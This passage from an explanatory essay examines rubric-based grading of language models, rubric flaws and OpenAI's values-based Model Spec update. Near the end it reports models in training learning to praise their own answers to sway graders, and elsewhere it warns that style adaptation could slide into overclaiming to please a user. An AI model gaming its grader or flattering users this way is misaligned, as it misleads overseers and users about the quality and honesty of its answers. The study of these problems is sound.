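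Changing the rubric did not always help. Tian and colleagues adapted two earlier rubric-changing methods to the same task, and both scored slightly below the matching fixed rubrics. GPT-5.4 wrote the rubrics and also graded the final scripts, which could have favoured the new method, but people who compared scripts blind also preferred the ones that method produced. A model may stop meeting a criterion if it is dropped once every response meets it, but Tian and colleagues found that their models still largely satisfied the earlier requirements.

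In both projects, a language model determines which differences matter. If it compares an overclaim with a careful paragraph, it could write "Makes no claim beyond the evidence" or "States the conclusion decisively". Encouragingly, many of the criteria in Rezaei and colleagues' experiments concerned evidence and uncertainty. But a model proposed these criteria, and they become the editor's standards only if she reads them and agrees.

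### Flaws in the rubrics themselves

A rubric can contain the right criteria and still reward the wrong response, as the rule with a weight of 2 did. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, looked for this problem in rubrics that human experts had written for professional and computing tasks. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the heavier weights tended to fall on the less essential criteria. However, GPT-5.5 decided which criteria were essential by playing a panel of five imaginary experts for each task. The result therefore shows that the human and simulated experts disagreed, but not which of them had the priorities right.

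Aich and colleagues also list nine ways a rubric can fail, including subjective language, missing criteria, redundancy and criteria that a response can game. They damaged 60 good rubrics in eight of these ways and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the flaw, if there was one. Claude was right 56.7% of the time. It recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound, and it never identified the flaw when the criteria gave a judge no basis for checking them. A simple classifier reached 75.0% using 17 measurements of each damaged rubric. But the classifier was given the changes in those measurements from the original version, while Claude saw only one version, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

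In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write deliberately bad responses that a rubric might overlook. A second model, which has not seen the rubric, points out the defects, and these become new criteria. This is a promising way to find paragraph A before training produces it. Rankings from the finished rubrics agreed with rankings from experts' own rubrics 9% better than those from the best alternative method.

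Another step in *Rubricon* is riskier for a standard like the editor's. The method compares responses from a stronger and a weaker language model, and deletes a criterion if the weaker model meets it noticeably more often. This usually removes criteria that reward the wrong thing. But suppose the stronger model writes more confidently and avoids overclaiming in 60% of its paragraphs, while the weaker one avoids it in 80%. The method would then classify the rule against overclaiming as misaligned and delete it.

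### OpenAI's turn towards values

One response to missing criteria is to write longer rubrics. OpenAI has recently taken the opposite approach in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier version that included default guidance on formatting and on a warm, empathetic conversational style. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) introduced a version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company reasons that models need to understand people's intentions and values to judge well in situations their instructions don't address.

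The update drops most of the detailed style guidance. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI argues that style should suit each user's language, culture and preferences, and that feedback and context are the evidence of those preferences. Other defaults, such as objectivity, are firmer. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can ask the model to take a side, but it should not infer such a request from what it thinks they would like to hear.

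In effect, people's reactions set the standard for style but not for honesty. This division is sensible as long as it is clear which is which, but a confident tone could be a matter of either. If a user keeps approving of "lowers" and disapproving of "lowered in these forty patients", a model that adapts its style to her could end up overclaiming. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, disputes the same boundary in another case. The update removed the instructions to love humanity and to be curious as part of the style guidance, and he thinks neither is a matter of style.

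The new Spec also addresses the difference between what people ask for and what they would endorse. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, a model fails its users if it aims for immediate approval, but it undermines their agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". For example, if a user might later regret an angry email, the model can say so, but it should not treat its guess about her later view as her decision. Infobae reports that a model comparing job offers may use a priority the user mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it states the assumption and lets her correct it.

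Under this approach, a chatbot would tell the editor that her favourite paragraph claims more than the evidence from its forty patients supports, and ask whether she still wants it. Her answer would show whether she changes her mind when someone points out the fault.

Describing the update as a move from rules to judgement may overstate the change. The new Spec keeps firm safety limits and the chain of command that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Mowshowitz considers it similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle hard cases. The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that current models do not yet fully reflect it and that OpenAI is still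 exploring how to train them on its principles. The update is therefore not yet evidence that a model trained on values judges hard cases better than one trained on detailed rules.

### Whether written standards escape the original problem

A written standard can have the same faults as people's choices, even though it leaves those choices out. People may endorse a principle when asked without having a settled view, just as they may give a non-attitude in a survey. The editor would probably agree that a writer should never claim more than the evidence shows, and she might agree just as readily that a writer should never bury a result in qualifications. She has to decide which matters more only when she judges a particular paragraph.

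The usual reply is that people should test principles against cases and revise whichever they are less sure of. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium. The developers who changed their criteria while grading did something like this, as did the participants who explained their values through choices they had made. It is a good reply, but it brings back judgements about cases, along with the biases that written standards were supposed to avoid. An editor who likes confident prose may revise her rule until it permits what she likes. It would help if she tested the rule on paragraphs written in the same flat tone, so that only the strength of the claims varied.

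The wording of a standard matters too. All the developers in Shankar and colleagues' study had a criterion against hashtags in the output. One meant that the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same automatic check, which looked for the symbol and so suited only the second. Asking about features instead of rules can also change people's answers. Developers can reduce this problem by showing people several wordings of a rule and asking what it implies for a few examples. The misunderstanding about hashtags became apparent because the developers could compare outputs with the check.

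Someone also has to choose whose standards count. OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets the limits within which developers and users can direct a model. The moral graph drew on 500 Americans, but the researchers chose the three requests and a language model wrote the stories. Defenders of written standards can answer that learning from people's choices also required someone to decide this, since OpenAI selected InstructGPT's contractors partly for agreement with its researchers. OpenAI still decides what the Model Spec says, but outsiders can read and criticize a written standard. Mowshowitz could object to the removal of an instruction because it had been in a public document, whereas nobody outside a company can object to a preference hidden in a reward model's weights.

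The most serious objection is that, however long the list is, a language model has to interpret it, and models often differ on which answers a principle favours. Klingefjord and colleagues consider an extreme version, in which developers ask for "good" or "wise" answers and rely on the meanings the model has already learned for those words. They think this could work, but nobody would know what the model's values were, or whether they were any better than the average of its training text. If the model's training included RLHF on people's clicks, it may have the same bias towards confident answers that the written standard was meant to correct.

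Some evidence suggests that graders respond to the wrong things. Rezaei and colleagues cite a case in which models in training learned to praise their own answers, for example by saying that the advice they were about to give was the most relevant, and the praise often convinced the grader. They also compared several graders' marks with people's marks on the same criteria. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the graders averaged 0.81 for everyday requests and 0.77 for expert ones.

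A narrow question still leaves the judge less freedom than a broad one. Deciding whether a paragraph gives the number of patients takes far less judgement than deciding which of two paragraphs is better. The standard "claims no more than the trial supports" falls between the two, because the judge has to know what a small trial can establish. In Rezaei and colleagues' experiments, human-written rubrics did better than a single overall mark on every benchmark, though often only slightly.

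As with a reward model, developers can test the judge on that criterion by changing only the strength of a claim and comparing the judge's marks with correct answers. The editor may not be able to supply those answers, since even crowdworkers who were looking for factual errors missed most of the errors in assertive prose. The answers would have to come from people who had read the trial report and knew how little a trial of forty patients can show.
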